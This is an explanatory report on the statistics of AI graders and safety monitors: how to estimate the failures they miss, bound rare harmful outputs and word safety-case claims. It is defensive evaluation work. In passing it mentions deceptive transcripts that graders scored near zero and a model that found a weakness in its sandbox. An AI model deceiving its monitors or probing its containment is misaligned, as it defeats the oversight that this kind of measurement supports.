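Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics*, the manual for a product that uses AI to sort documents, gives the same formula with a Clopper-Pearson interval. According to ACEDS, elusion tests are being used alongside or instead of older checks, partly because estimating sensitivity from a random sample of the whole collection takes too much labelling when relevant documents are scarce.

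The elusion rate is 1 minus the negative predictive value, so it is low whenever failures are rare, even if the grader is poor. To assess sensitivity, the developer has to convert the elusion rate into a number of missed failures and compare that with the number caught. The next table does this for the running example, which has 95 confirmed catches, assuming the experts find no failures in the sample.

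| Passed outputs labelled | Chance of finding any of the 5 misses | Upper bound on misses if none found | Lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5% | about 3,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 5% | about 300 | 24% |
| 1 million | 41% | 28 | 77% |
| 4.5 million | 95% | 5 | 95% |

A developer who labels 10,000 passed outputs and finds no failures can't rule out that the grader catches only 3% of failures. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the five misses, the developer would have to label about 4.5 million passed outputs, which would take 37 working years at a minute each. Labelling a sample works much better when failures are common. If 1 in 100 outputs were a failure, the same grader would miss about 5,000, and a sample of 10,000 passed outputs would contain five of those misses on average.

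An elusion test can also leave out failures missed elsewhere in the process. Another article from ACEDS warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate the share of relevant documents found, and recommends also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed. Suppose reviewers in the running example wrongly dismiss 10 of the 95 real failures that the grader flagged. The whole process then finds 85 of 100 failures, or 85%. Even a perfect audit of the passed outputs would find only the grader's five misses, so the estimated share would be 85 of 90, or 94%.

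An audit can also miss failures in outputs that the grader never read. Relativity's software excludes documents that the model could not process from the elusion rate and reports them as a separate error rate. An audit of AI outputs should therefore sample from everything the system produced, rather than only from graded outputs. Sampling only graded outputs would have missed the transcripts that Anthropic's first search for internet access overlooked.

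Relativity's figures assume that human labels are correct. Imperfect labels matter less when comparing two methods, as *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) did by having assessors independently judge a probability sample. But they matter a lot when counting very rare failures. If experts wrongly called 1 in 100,000 acceptable outputs a failure, 4.5 million labels would produce 45 false failures and about two real ones. Experts would have to reread all 47 or so to find the real ones. Reviewers who know that the grader passed everything in the sample may expect to find no failures, so it helps to mix in some flagged outputs and hide the grader's verdicts.

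Despite its cost, a random audit can reveal failures the grader cannot recognise, because the grader has no influence on which outputs the experts read. A company with several layers of monitoring, such as OpenAI, could automate part of this work by sending a random share of the outputs one layer clears to a stronger layer. If the share were 5%, the stronger layer would check about 500,000 extra outputs in the running example, with a 23% chance of receiving at least one of the five misses. Over 20 similar batches, it would receive about five of the 100 misses. The developer would learn only of those the stronger layer recognised, so failures that neither layer can recognise would remain hidden.

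### Sampling by score

Outputs that score just below a grader's threshold are usually more likely to be failures than outputs that score near zero. An auditor can therefore label a larger share of those near the threshold, then correct for the uneven sampling with inverse-probability weighting, which weights each failure found by 1 divided by its chance of selection.

Suppose that four of the five misses in the running example are among the 100,000 passed outputs with the highest scores. The auditor can label 100,000 outputs in total and chooses half of them from this high-scoring group.

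| | Just below the threshold | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Passed outputs | 100,000 | about 9.89 million |
| Labels | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 2 | 1 in 198 |
| Weight of each failure found | 2 | 198 |
| True misses | 4 | 1 |
| Average number found | 2 | 0.005 |

The auditor has a 94% chance of finding at least one miss, compared with 5% for a simple random sample of the same size. If the sample contains two of the misses near the threshold and no other misses, the estimated total is 2 × 2 = 4, which is close to the true number.

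But about one sample in 198 includes the low-scored miss, and the estimate then jumps to around 202. The method is unbiased because these rare, large overestimates balance the usual small underestimates. An auditor who draws only one sample will almost certainly underestimate the low-scored misses and see no sign of a problem. The usual formula for the standard error uses only the failures in the sample, so it typically gives about 2, while the true standard error is about 14.

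Sampling by score also raises the upper bound on the number of missed failures. If none of the 50,000 labelled low-scored outputs is a failure, as many as 590 misses could remain among the low-scored outputs. A simple random sample of 100,000 with no failures would have limited the total to about 300. So although sampling by score is a good way to find some misses, it is a poor way to show that few remain.

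Its success also depends on the grader giving missed failures relatively high scores. If all five had low scores, the auditor would have only a 2.5% chance of finding any. Graders do sometimes give failures very low scores, as they did with the deceptive transcripts that people could recognise but graders scored at about 0.

Pinterest uses a version of this method for its daily estimate of how often users see posts that break its rules. Dobi and colleagues give each post a selection weight. In one setting, it is:

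selection weight = views × (risk score + small constant)

The risk score comes from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. The constant ensures that even a post with a score of zero might be selected, and a post with no score gets the day's median. The chance of selecting a post on any one draw, here called c, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A language model then labels each selected post as 1 for a violation or 0 otherwise, and the estimate is:

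share of views = sum of (views × label / c) / sum of (views / c)

Dividing by c corrects for sampling risky posts more often. If the risk model gets worse, the estimates should become less precise rather than biased. In a simulation, this method gave narrower intervals than sampling by views alone for the same number of labels. Dobi and colleagues also track the effective sample size, which falls when the weights are very uneven. By their formula, the 100,000 labels in the example above give about as much precision as 51,000 from a simple random sample.

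Pinterest's enforcement models affect which posts the system samples, but not how it labels them. The system can therefore find violations that those models scored too low, if it samples them and the language model recognises them. Violations that the language model can't recognise will appear only in the random subsample that people review each day, or when experts label new test sets. Like any small random audit, that subsample has difficulty catching rare failures. Pinterest also counts views, which suits its purpose, but a severe failure may do most of its harm to a single viewer.

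### Comparing what two graders find

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate how many failures two graders both missed.

Suppose that reviewers confirm 95 failures among the first grader's flags and 90 among those of a second grader, with 88 found by both. The second grader caught 88 of the first grader's 95, or 92.6%. If it also caught 92.6% of all failures, the total is:

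estimated total = 95 × 90 / 88 ≈ 97.2

Together, the graders found 95 + 90 − 88 = 97 different failures, so the estimate implies that they missed almost nothing. Another way to calculate the number missed by both is:

missed by both ≈ found only by the first × found only by the second / found by both = 7 × 2 / 88 ≈ 0.16

The running example has 100 failures, so the graders missed three. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent. Here the correlation between their misses is 0.38, slightly less than the average of 0.42 that Hossain and colleagues measured between errors of frontier models from different companies. A positive correlation makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many failures remain.

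Failures that neither grader can recognise don't affect the estimate. If the batch contained 50 more of them, the counts would still be 95, 90 and 88, and the estimate would still be 97 when the true total was 150. No amount of data from the same two graders can reveal this error. In the extreme case, two copies of a model that always agreed would appear to have missed nothing.

The second grader is still worth running because it found two new failures, though it required perhaps 10,000 more reviews. When failures are common enough to check by hand, an estimate much higher than the number found is a useful warning. The estimate is usually too low because the graders tend to miss the same failures, so a developer should treat it as a rough minimum.

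Capture-recapture is more trustworthy when the second list comes from a different kind of evidence, such as user complaints. If the grader caught 95 severe failures, including eight of the ten that users reported, the estimated total is 95 × 10 / 8, or about 119. This is the same as measuring sensitivity on ten known failures, so the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval for sensitivity of 44% to 97%. The estimate also assumes that the failures users report are as easy for the grader to catch as the others.

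Another such source, described on OpenAI's alignment blog, is how users respond during a conversation. OpenAI uses reasoning models to search these responses for subtle signs that the model the users were talking to did something wrong, even if they haven't noticed. This can reveal failures in answers that look acceptable on their own. It is unlikely to help when the user wanted the harmful output, since someone who asked for weapon instructions and got working ones has no reason to seem dissatisfied.

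### Steering generation towards failures

Other methods generate new outputs under conditions that make failures more likely, then correct for those conditions to estimate the model's ordinary failure rate. They don't find the failures a grader missed in an existing batch. But if a developer knew from separate evidence that a batch should contain about 100 failures, and reviewers had confirmed only 50, the developer could tell that the grader had missed many.

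The usual correction is importance sampling. Suppose that 1% of prompts are about a topic on which the model fails once in 1,000 answers, and that it never fails on anything else. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 100,000, and 10,000 ordinary prompts would produce 0.1 failures on average. If the developer instead takes half of the 10,000 prompts from that topic, the expected number is five. The topic is now 50 times as common as in ordinary use, so each failure counts as one-fiftieth of a failure:

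estimated failure rate = 5 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 1 in 100,000

The developer has to know where failures are likely, and the cross-entropy method learns this from the failures it finds. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied it to school mathematics problems made from templates, each with about 100,000 variants that differed in names and numbers. The method first chooses every value with equal probability. It then finds which values occur most often in the wrong answers and moves the probabilities one-tenth of the way towards those values. After ten rounds, it draws 10% to 50% of its samples by ordinary sampling. With 10%, no failure can have a weight above 10, which prevents the very large weights that can arise when sampling by score.

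The method worked because the errors were concentrated. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81% of the failures on one template occurred when a particular quantity was 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. On that template, the method needed 156 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for an equally narrow interval. The next largest reduction was 17-fold. The median across the 17 model-template pairs was about 4.6-fold, with 10% ordinary sampling and the most votes per answer.

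Kim and colleagues took the majority answer from several attempts, which removes most occasional slips and leaves the errors that a model makes consistently. The saving fell from 156-fold with 16 votes to 1.06-fold with four. Many severe failures resemble occasional slips, since a single answer with working weapon instructions does harm even if 15 other attempts would have produced refusals.

The cross-entropy method also depends on finding some failures, because a round that produces none leaves the probabilities unchanged. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten rounds of 10,000 samples would have a 37% chance of producing no failures, in which case the developer would have gained nothing over ordinary sampling. Kim and colleagues mostly measured failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and excluded model-template pairs with too few failures.

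A method that learns from the failures it has found may also concentrate on one pattern and neglect another. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), which is about engineering systems, notes that the estimates become less stable when failures occur in several separate regions. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem in models that write code. Importance sampling gave estimates far below the directly counted failure rate when the steered samples included few of the faulty programs that the target model produced, and far above it when a single rare failure dominated the estimate.

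A confidence interval doesn't necessarily reveal this. Ray and Thakkar (2026) point out in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that rare-event methods typically report either a single estimate or an interval that is accurate only for large samples. Kim and colleagues could check their intervals because they had stored answers to every variant of each problem, and they reported only settings in which the intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. A developer who doesn't know the true rate of severe failures can't make this check.

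Researchers have also steered the answers rather than the prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) let the original model write part of many answers, use its internal activations to judge which seem likely to end in the failure, and spend more of the remaining samples on those. They therefore don't need to train or choose a second distribution to sample from. The method improved efficiency on safety-related tasks, but it depends on the activations giving some early sign of the failure.

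### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A test can also provide information about failures that never occurred in it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces a given harmful behaviour. Two prompts may both get refusals in a test, even though one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer and the other 1 in a billion. As users send more prompts, the highest elicitation probability among them rises, and Jones and colleagues found that this rise is often predictable.

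They convert each elicitation probability e into a score:

score = −ln(−ln e)

They then take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the expected score of the riskiest prompt in a larger set. The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. For many distributions, those values follow the Gumbel distribution.

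Imagine that the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1 million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The power of ten in those odds has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

| Prompts | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
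| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer could test 1,000 prompts, see only refusals, and still forecast that the riskiest of the next 100,000 prompts will have about a 1 in 60 chance of getting a harmful answer. That is more than 100 times the chance for the riskiest prompt in the test.

Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts rather than the riskiest ten. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. One reason is that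 each forecast depends on just ten prompts, which would differ in another test.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as those in real use, and it doesn't account for attackers who change their prompts after a refusal. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the line to continue to much larger numbers, which is plausible but hard to check. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to the 10 million outputs of the running example would extend it ten times further than they did.

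*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* extrapolates across versions of the model rather than to more prompts. It gradually blends the model with another version that fails more often, measures the failure rate in the blends where failures are common, and extends the trend back to the original model. On harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row, the method distinguished those the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would never answer. It did this as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many attempts. The trend is empirical rather than derived from theory, and it may not hold in other settings.

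### Who decides which steered outputs are failures

Each of these methods needs a way to recognise a failure. Kim and colleagues compared answers with known solutions. In most of their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which needs one pass through the model and no grader. The earlier study *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), in which importance sampling tended to work best, looked for a single chosen token. Most severe failures have no answer key and can take many forms. Jones and colleagues covered more forms when they counted any answer that contained a certain keyword, but they would still have missed harmful answers that used other words.

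A developer can't find a grader's misses by having that same grader score the steered outputs, because it counts a failure it doesn't recognise as a success, however often the model produces it. In a forecast, a prompt that leads only to such failures would appear to have an elicitation probability of zero, so it would not be among the ten prompts that determine the line.

Because the cross-entropy method uses the grader to decide which prompts to sample, it also draws fewer prompts from topics where the grader misses failures. Suppose that topics A and B each make up 1% of prompts and account for half of all failures, but the grader recognises only the failures from A. After ten rounds with the settings that Kim and colleagues used and 10% ordinary sampling, about 59% of the prompts would be about A, and B's share would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. Experts who then checked the final sample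 would see fewer failures from B than in an ordinary random sample of the same size, and each failure from B would have about 140 times the weight of one from A.

If experts label the outputs from the start, steering can reveal failures that the grader misses, with far fewer labels than random labelling requires. If steering raises the failure rate to 1 in 10, experts would need to label about 3,000 outputs to find 299 failures, instead of 30 million. The developer could then test the grader on those failures. But the 299 are not a random sample of real failures, so they have to be weighted to match ordinary use. If three of them come from a pattern that causes half of all failures in ordinary use, the weighted set is equivalent to only about 12 independent failures. Even if the grader caught all 299, the upper bound on its miss rate would be roughly 22% instead of 1%.

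## What can a safety case claim when the grader finds nothing?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Suppose a grader screened a million outputs, people reviewed every output it flagged and found no severe failures, and the developer wants to use this result as evidence. Either such failures are very rare or the grader missed them, so a claim about the failure rate has to allow for both possibilities.

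### Combining the two uncertainties

A failure turns up in screening only if it occurs, which has probability p for each output, and the grader catches it, which has probability Se. If outputs are independent, the chance of finding no failures in n outputs is (1 − p × Se)^n. Setting that to 5% gives, for rare failures:

upper bound on p ≈ 3 / (n × Se)

If a perfect grader finds no failures in a million outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million. If the grader catches only half of failures, the bound is 6 in a million, the same as for a perfect grader that read half a million outputs.

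The developer doesn't know Se, though, and has only a lower bound on it from a test on known failures. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, the developer can allow 2.5% for each bound, which replaces the 3 in the formula with 3.69. If the grader flags 59 of 59 known failures:

lower bound on Se = 0.025^(1/59) = 0.939

upper bound on p = 3.69 / (1,000,000 × 0.939) = 3.9 in a million

The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the base rate is at most about 4 in a million, which would exclude the running example's rate of 10 in a million. Splitting the 5% error allowance into 4% for the screened outputs and 1% for the known failures would lower the bound slightly, to 3.5 in a million, but the developer has to choose the split before seeing the results.

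| Known failures, all flagged | Lower bound on Se | Upper bound on the base rate after a million clean outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0.025 | 148 in a million |
| 5 | 0.48 | 7.7 in a million |
| 10 | 0.69 | 5.3 in a million |
| 59 | 0.939 | 3.9 in a million |
| 299 | 0.988 | 3.7 in a million |

Testing the grader on the first few known failures tightens the bound on the base rate far more than testing it on the rest. Even a lower bound of 0.5 on the grader's sensitivity (Se) limits the base rate to 7.4 in a million. But if Se may be zero, there is no bound, because a grader that recognises no failures gives a clean result at any base rate. Even if the grader catches every known failure in testing, its Se in real use may be zero if the failures there are unlike the known ones. If it caught only 1% of the real failures, the bound would be about 370 in a million.

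A developer who keeps using the grader to block outputs may care more about the failures it misses. The test with 59 known failures limits these to at most 0.061 / 0.939 = 0.065 for each failure caught. Caught failures occur at most 3.69 times in a million outputs, so missed failures occur at most 0.24 times in a million. With 299 known failures, the bound on missed failures falls to 0.046 in a million, about a fifth of its earlier value, although the larger test barely changed the bound on the base rate.

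In both calculations, Se has to cover the reviewers as well as the grader, since a reviewer who dismisses a real failure also produces a clean result. The developer can measure their combined sensitivity by mixing known failures into the outputs that the grader and reviewers check.

### The evidential ceiling

The upper bound shows which failure rates a clean result excludes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model, one with a higher harm rate and one with half that rate. If n test prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by:

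likelihood ratio = ((1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate))^n

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. A benchmark gives its strongest evidence of safety when no prompt produces harm, and relabelling or averaging the results afterwards cannot strengthen that evidence.

The next table applies this to AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 harmful prompts.

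| Higher harm rate | Chance of a clean run at that rate | Effect of a clean run on the odds of the higher rate | Effect of one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | divides them by 13.7 | divides them by 6.8 |
| 1 in 200 | 7.4% | divides them by 3.7 | divides them by 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | divides them by 1.3 | multiplies them by 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | divides them by 1.03 | multiplies them by 1.9 |
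| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | divides them by 1.003 | multiplies them by 2.0 |

A clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100. A model with that rate should give about five harmful answers, so even a run with one favours a lower rate. But a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on AdvBench, and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. A clean run is almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000, while a single harmful answer doubles the odds of that rate relative to one half as high.

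Kaur then calculates the failure rate below which no feasible benchmark helps. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent trials, and a clean result is useful only if it at least halves the odds, that rate is about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim any particular harm is that rare, because nobody has good measurements of how often models help with, say, biological weapons.

Halving the odds may be far too little for a severe failure. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Kaur's decision rule requires a clean result to divide the odds by 100. A test would need 915 prompts to do this for a harm rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

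These figures assume that the trials are approximately independent and the scoring rule is fixed. Kaur's harm rate counts only harm that the scoring rule detects, so the results are worse when a grader misses harmful answers. If the grader catches half of them, a model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has an 86% chance of passing StrongREJECT and a 77% chance of passing AdvBench. The rate below which no feasible benchmark helps doubles to about 1 in 36,000.

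Kaur points out that a stricter scoring rule can detect more harm and so make a benchmark useful again. This works only if the extra flags are more common for the riskier model, because false alarms that are equally common for both models add no evidence.

The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption about cost. A developer who uses a grader to screen ordinary traffic can go well beyond it. With 10 million outputs and a sensitivity of 95%, a clean result would halve the odds of harm rates as low as about 1 in 7 million. At that scale, the grader's sensitivity to real failures and the choice of traffic are likely to limit the claim more than the number of trials.

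Skilled attempts to provoke a failure can also provide more evidence per trial. Kaur gives an example of a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But even a campaign of a hundred prompts counts as one trial, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the last answer. If the grader recognised only half of the successful campaigns, finding no failure would divide the odds by only 1.7.

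To measure how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, developers need a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

### Can testing establish very low failure rates?

Aviation software was supposed to fail less than about once in a billion flight hours, and Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing could show this. By the rule of three, showing it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Engineers hoped to avoid so much testing by running several separately written flight-control programs side by side and multiplying their failure rates. Butler and Finelli objected that multiplying assumes the programs fail independently, which nobody could verify at such low rates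 either. The same objection applies to multiplying the miss rates of two graders.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian statistics to reach a similar conclusion the same year. If someone starts with no strong opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about 50%. After a million clean outputs, the odds that the next million will be clean are about even, even with a perfect grader. To claim with 95% confidence that the next billion outputs will contain fewer than one failure on average, a developer would need about 3 billion clean outputs.

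One reply is that experience with similar systems, careful development and proofs about the design can all give evaluators reason to expect a low failure rate before testing begins. Kaur's decision rule shows how much these prior expectations can matter. The next table keeps the cost ratio of 100 and compares harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000.

| Odds of the higher rate before the test | Clean prompts needed |
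|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | about 13,800 |
| Even | about 9,200 |
| 1 to 9 | about 4,800 |
| 1 to 99 | about 20 |

In the last row, the conclusion depends almost entirely on earlier evidence, and the test adds little. That may be reasonable, but the safety case then needs a justification for the odds of 1 to 99, and 20 clean prompts don't test those odds.

Design arguments can support stronger claims, because they can rule out a failure rather than estimate its rate. An agent on a computer with no network connection can't send stolen data to an outsider, however often it tries. But the argument fails if one of its premises is false. If it has a 90% chance of being right, it lowers the expected failure rate by a factor of ten. Getting from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion this way would require 99.9% confidence in the argument. That much confidence is hard to justify when one of OpenAI's models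 spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox and found one.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining several kinds of evidence justifies stronger claims than testing alone, but concluded that the combined evidence was still too weak for the most critical software. Their argument supports using design evidence and grader results together, and being suspicious of any safety case that multiplies them to get a very low rate.

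### How developers report finding nothing

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, examined one claim from each of eight AI developers to see how they reported results at or near zero. Three developers gave a count and said what they were counting. The last column of the table shows the upper bound each count would give if the attempts or challenges were an independent random sample.

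| Model | Successes | What the developer counted | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 0 of 10 | attempts at one task | 26% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | challenges, with 30 attempts at each | 53% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | hacking challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each | 21% |

The selected claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft gave no denominator, and Singh found no suitable document from Mistral. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0% rate of self-harm failures, which could mean none in ten or, after rounding, four in a thousand. Singh's audit can't show how common these practices are, because Singh examined only one claim per developer and preferred documents that reported a zero with a count. The four developers may also have given denominators elsewhere.

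Even a precise count of failures can use the wrong unit. Kaur describes a report on Anthropic's Claude 2 in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. The published figure counts prompts, so it doesn't show how often users would see a harmful response.

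*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports zeros carefully. The study ran AI agents repeatedly on office tasks and recorded how often they did damage. When an agent did no damage in eight runs, the study lists the task as "no damage observed" and gives a 95% interval of 0% to 36.9% for the damage rate. On another task, the same agent did damage in 4 of 16 runs, so an auditor who tried that task once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

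Zhu and Chang (2026) state in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* which conclusions a result doesn't support. They tested a fault detector on 20 working parts of a simulated system, and it raised no false alarms. They report an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, compare it with a limit of 20% set in advance, and warn that it doesn't guarantee a rate of 5%. They also list separately the cases that had too little data to judge. A grader's report could likewise list the outputs the grader never read, so that nobody counts them as clean.

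### Laboratory standards and AI guidance

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to validate any method it develops or modifies by gathering evidence that the method suits its intended use. The standard lists the detection limit among the characteristics that this evidence can cover, along with bias, selectivity and robustness. If the laboratory later changes the method in a way that affects the validation, it has to validate the method again. A laboratory that follows this practice knows what its test can miss before a customer's sample arrives, and an outside accreditation body can check the records.

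Guidance on AI evaluation is newer and less strict. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026 for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and avoiding claims that go beyond the evidence. When a grader finds no failures, evaluators need an exact upper bound on the failure rate instead of a standard error.

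*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a second NIST report (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends regression models that estimate how difficult each test item is. Similar models could estimate which failures are hard for a grader to catch. Fitting these models requires examples of misses, so developers would have to include failures subtle enough for the grader to miss.

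*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance for outside evaluators, deals most directly with graders. It calls for validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and checking the grader's bias and calibration. That works for a benchmark on which right and wrong answers are both common, but severe failures are too rare to appear in most representative samples, so a developer would also need to test the grader on known failures. The guidance mostly covers tests of what models can do and leaves red-teaming, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results to other documents.

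A developer could adopt the laboratory approach without waiting for a standard. Before screening, it would publish the grader's item detection limit, its miss rate on each type of known failure, and its false-positive rate on realistic acceptable outputs. It would repeat the tests after any change to the model, prompt or threshold.

### Writing the claim

A claim based on a clean result should state the type of failure, the population of outputs, the number of outputs screened, the number of known failures tested, and the bounds with their confidence level, because each can change what the claim means.

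A clean result on one kind of text puts no bound on the failure rate in another. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, prompts from the same benchmark had an average similarity of about 0.18, while benchmark prompts and real queries averaged about 0.06. Kaur notes that the queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks.

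The developer also has to fix the number of outputs in advance. A developer who keeps screening until they get a clean run of a million, or reports only the clean months, can't use the ordinary bound. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same bound for a detector of AI-written text, warns that stopping based on the results requires a different method. It adds that the bound does not predict that the next run will be clean.

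If the known failures come from shared templates, the claim should include that fact. Kaur recommends using a beta-binomial model, which lets the miss rate vary between templates, instead of putting an effective sample size into the exact formula. For the earlier example of 300 test failures from 10 templates with a correlation of 0.5, the beta-binomial model gives an upper bound of about 7% on the miss rate, compared with 14% from the exact formula.

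Here is an overstated claim:

> The model does not help people make biological weapons. An automated grader checked a million conversations and found no cases.

A defensible version is longer:

From March to May, a grader read 1 million conversations, chosen at random from all English text conversations with version 3 of the model. It flagged 1,020. Reviewers read all of these and confirmed no case in which the model gave explicit, working instructions for a biological weapon. The same grader and reviewers had earlier caught 59 of 59 known failures of this kind, each from a separate scenario written by outside experts. If real failures are no harder to catch than these, at most about 4 in a million conversations in this population contained one (95% confidence, allowing for uncertainty in both the failure rate and the grader's sensitivity). The known failures were at levels 4 and 5 on a five-point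 scale of explicitness. The grader's estimated item detection limit is 3.5, so it may miss many less explicit failures. The bound does not cover those failures, other languages, images or later versions of the model.

A regulator can use the second version to calculate how many failures could occur each year. If people have a billion such conversations with the model each year, the bound allows up to about 3,900 explicit failures, of which the grader and reviewers could miss about 240. For a harm this severe, the safety case would need a much larger clean sample and more known failures, or strong evidence of another kind, such as tests showing that the model lacks the knowledge to make the weapon.
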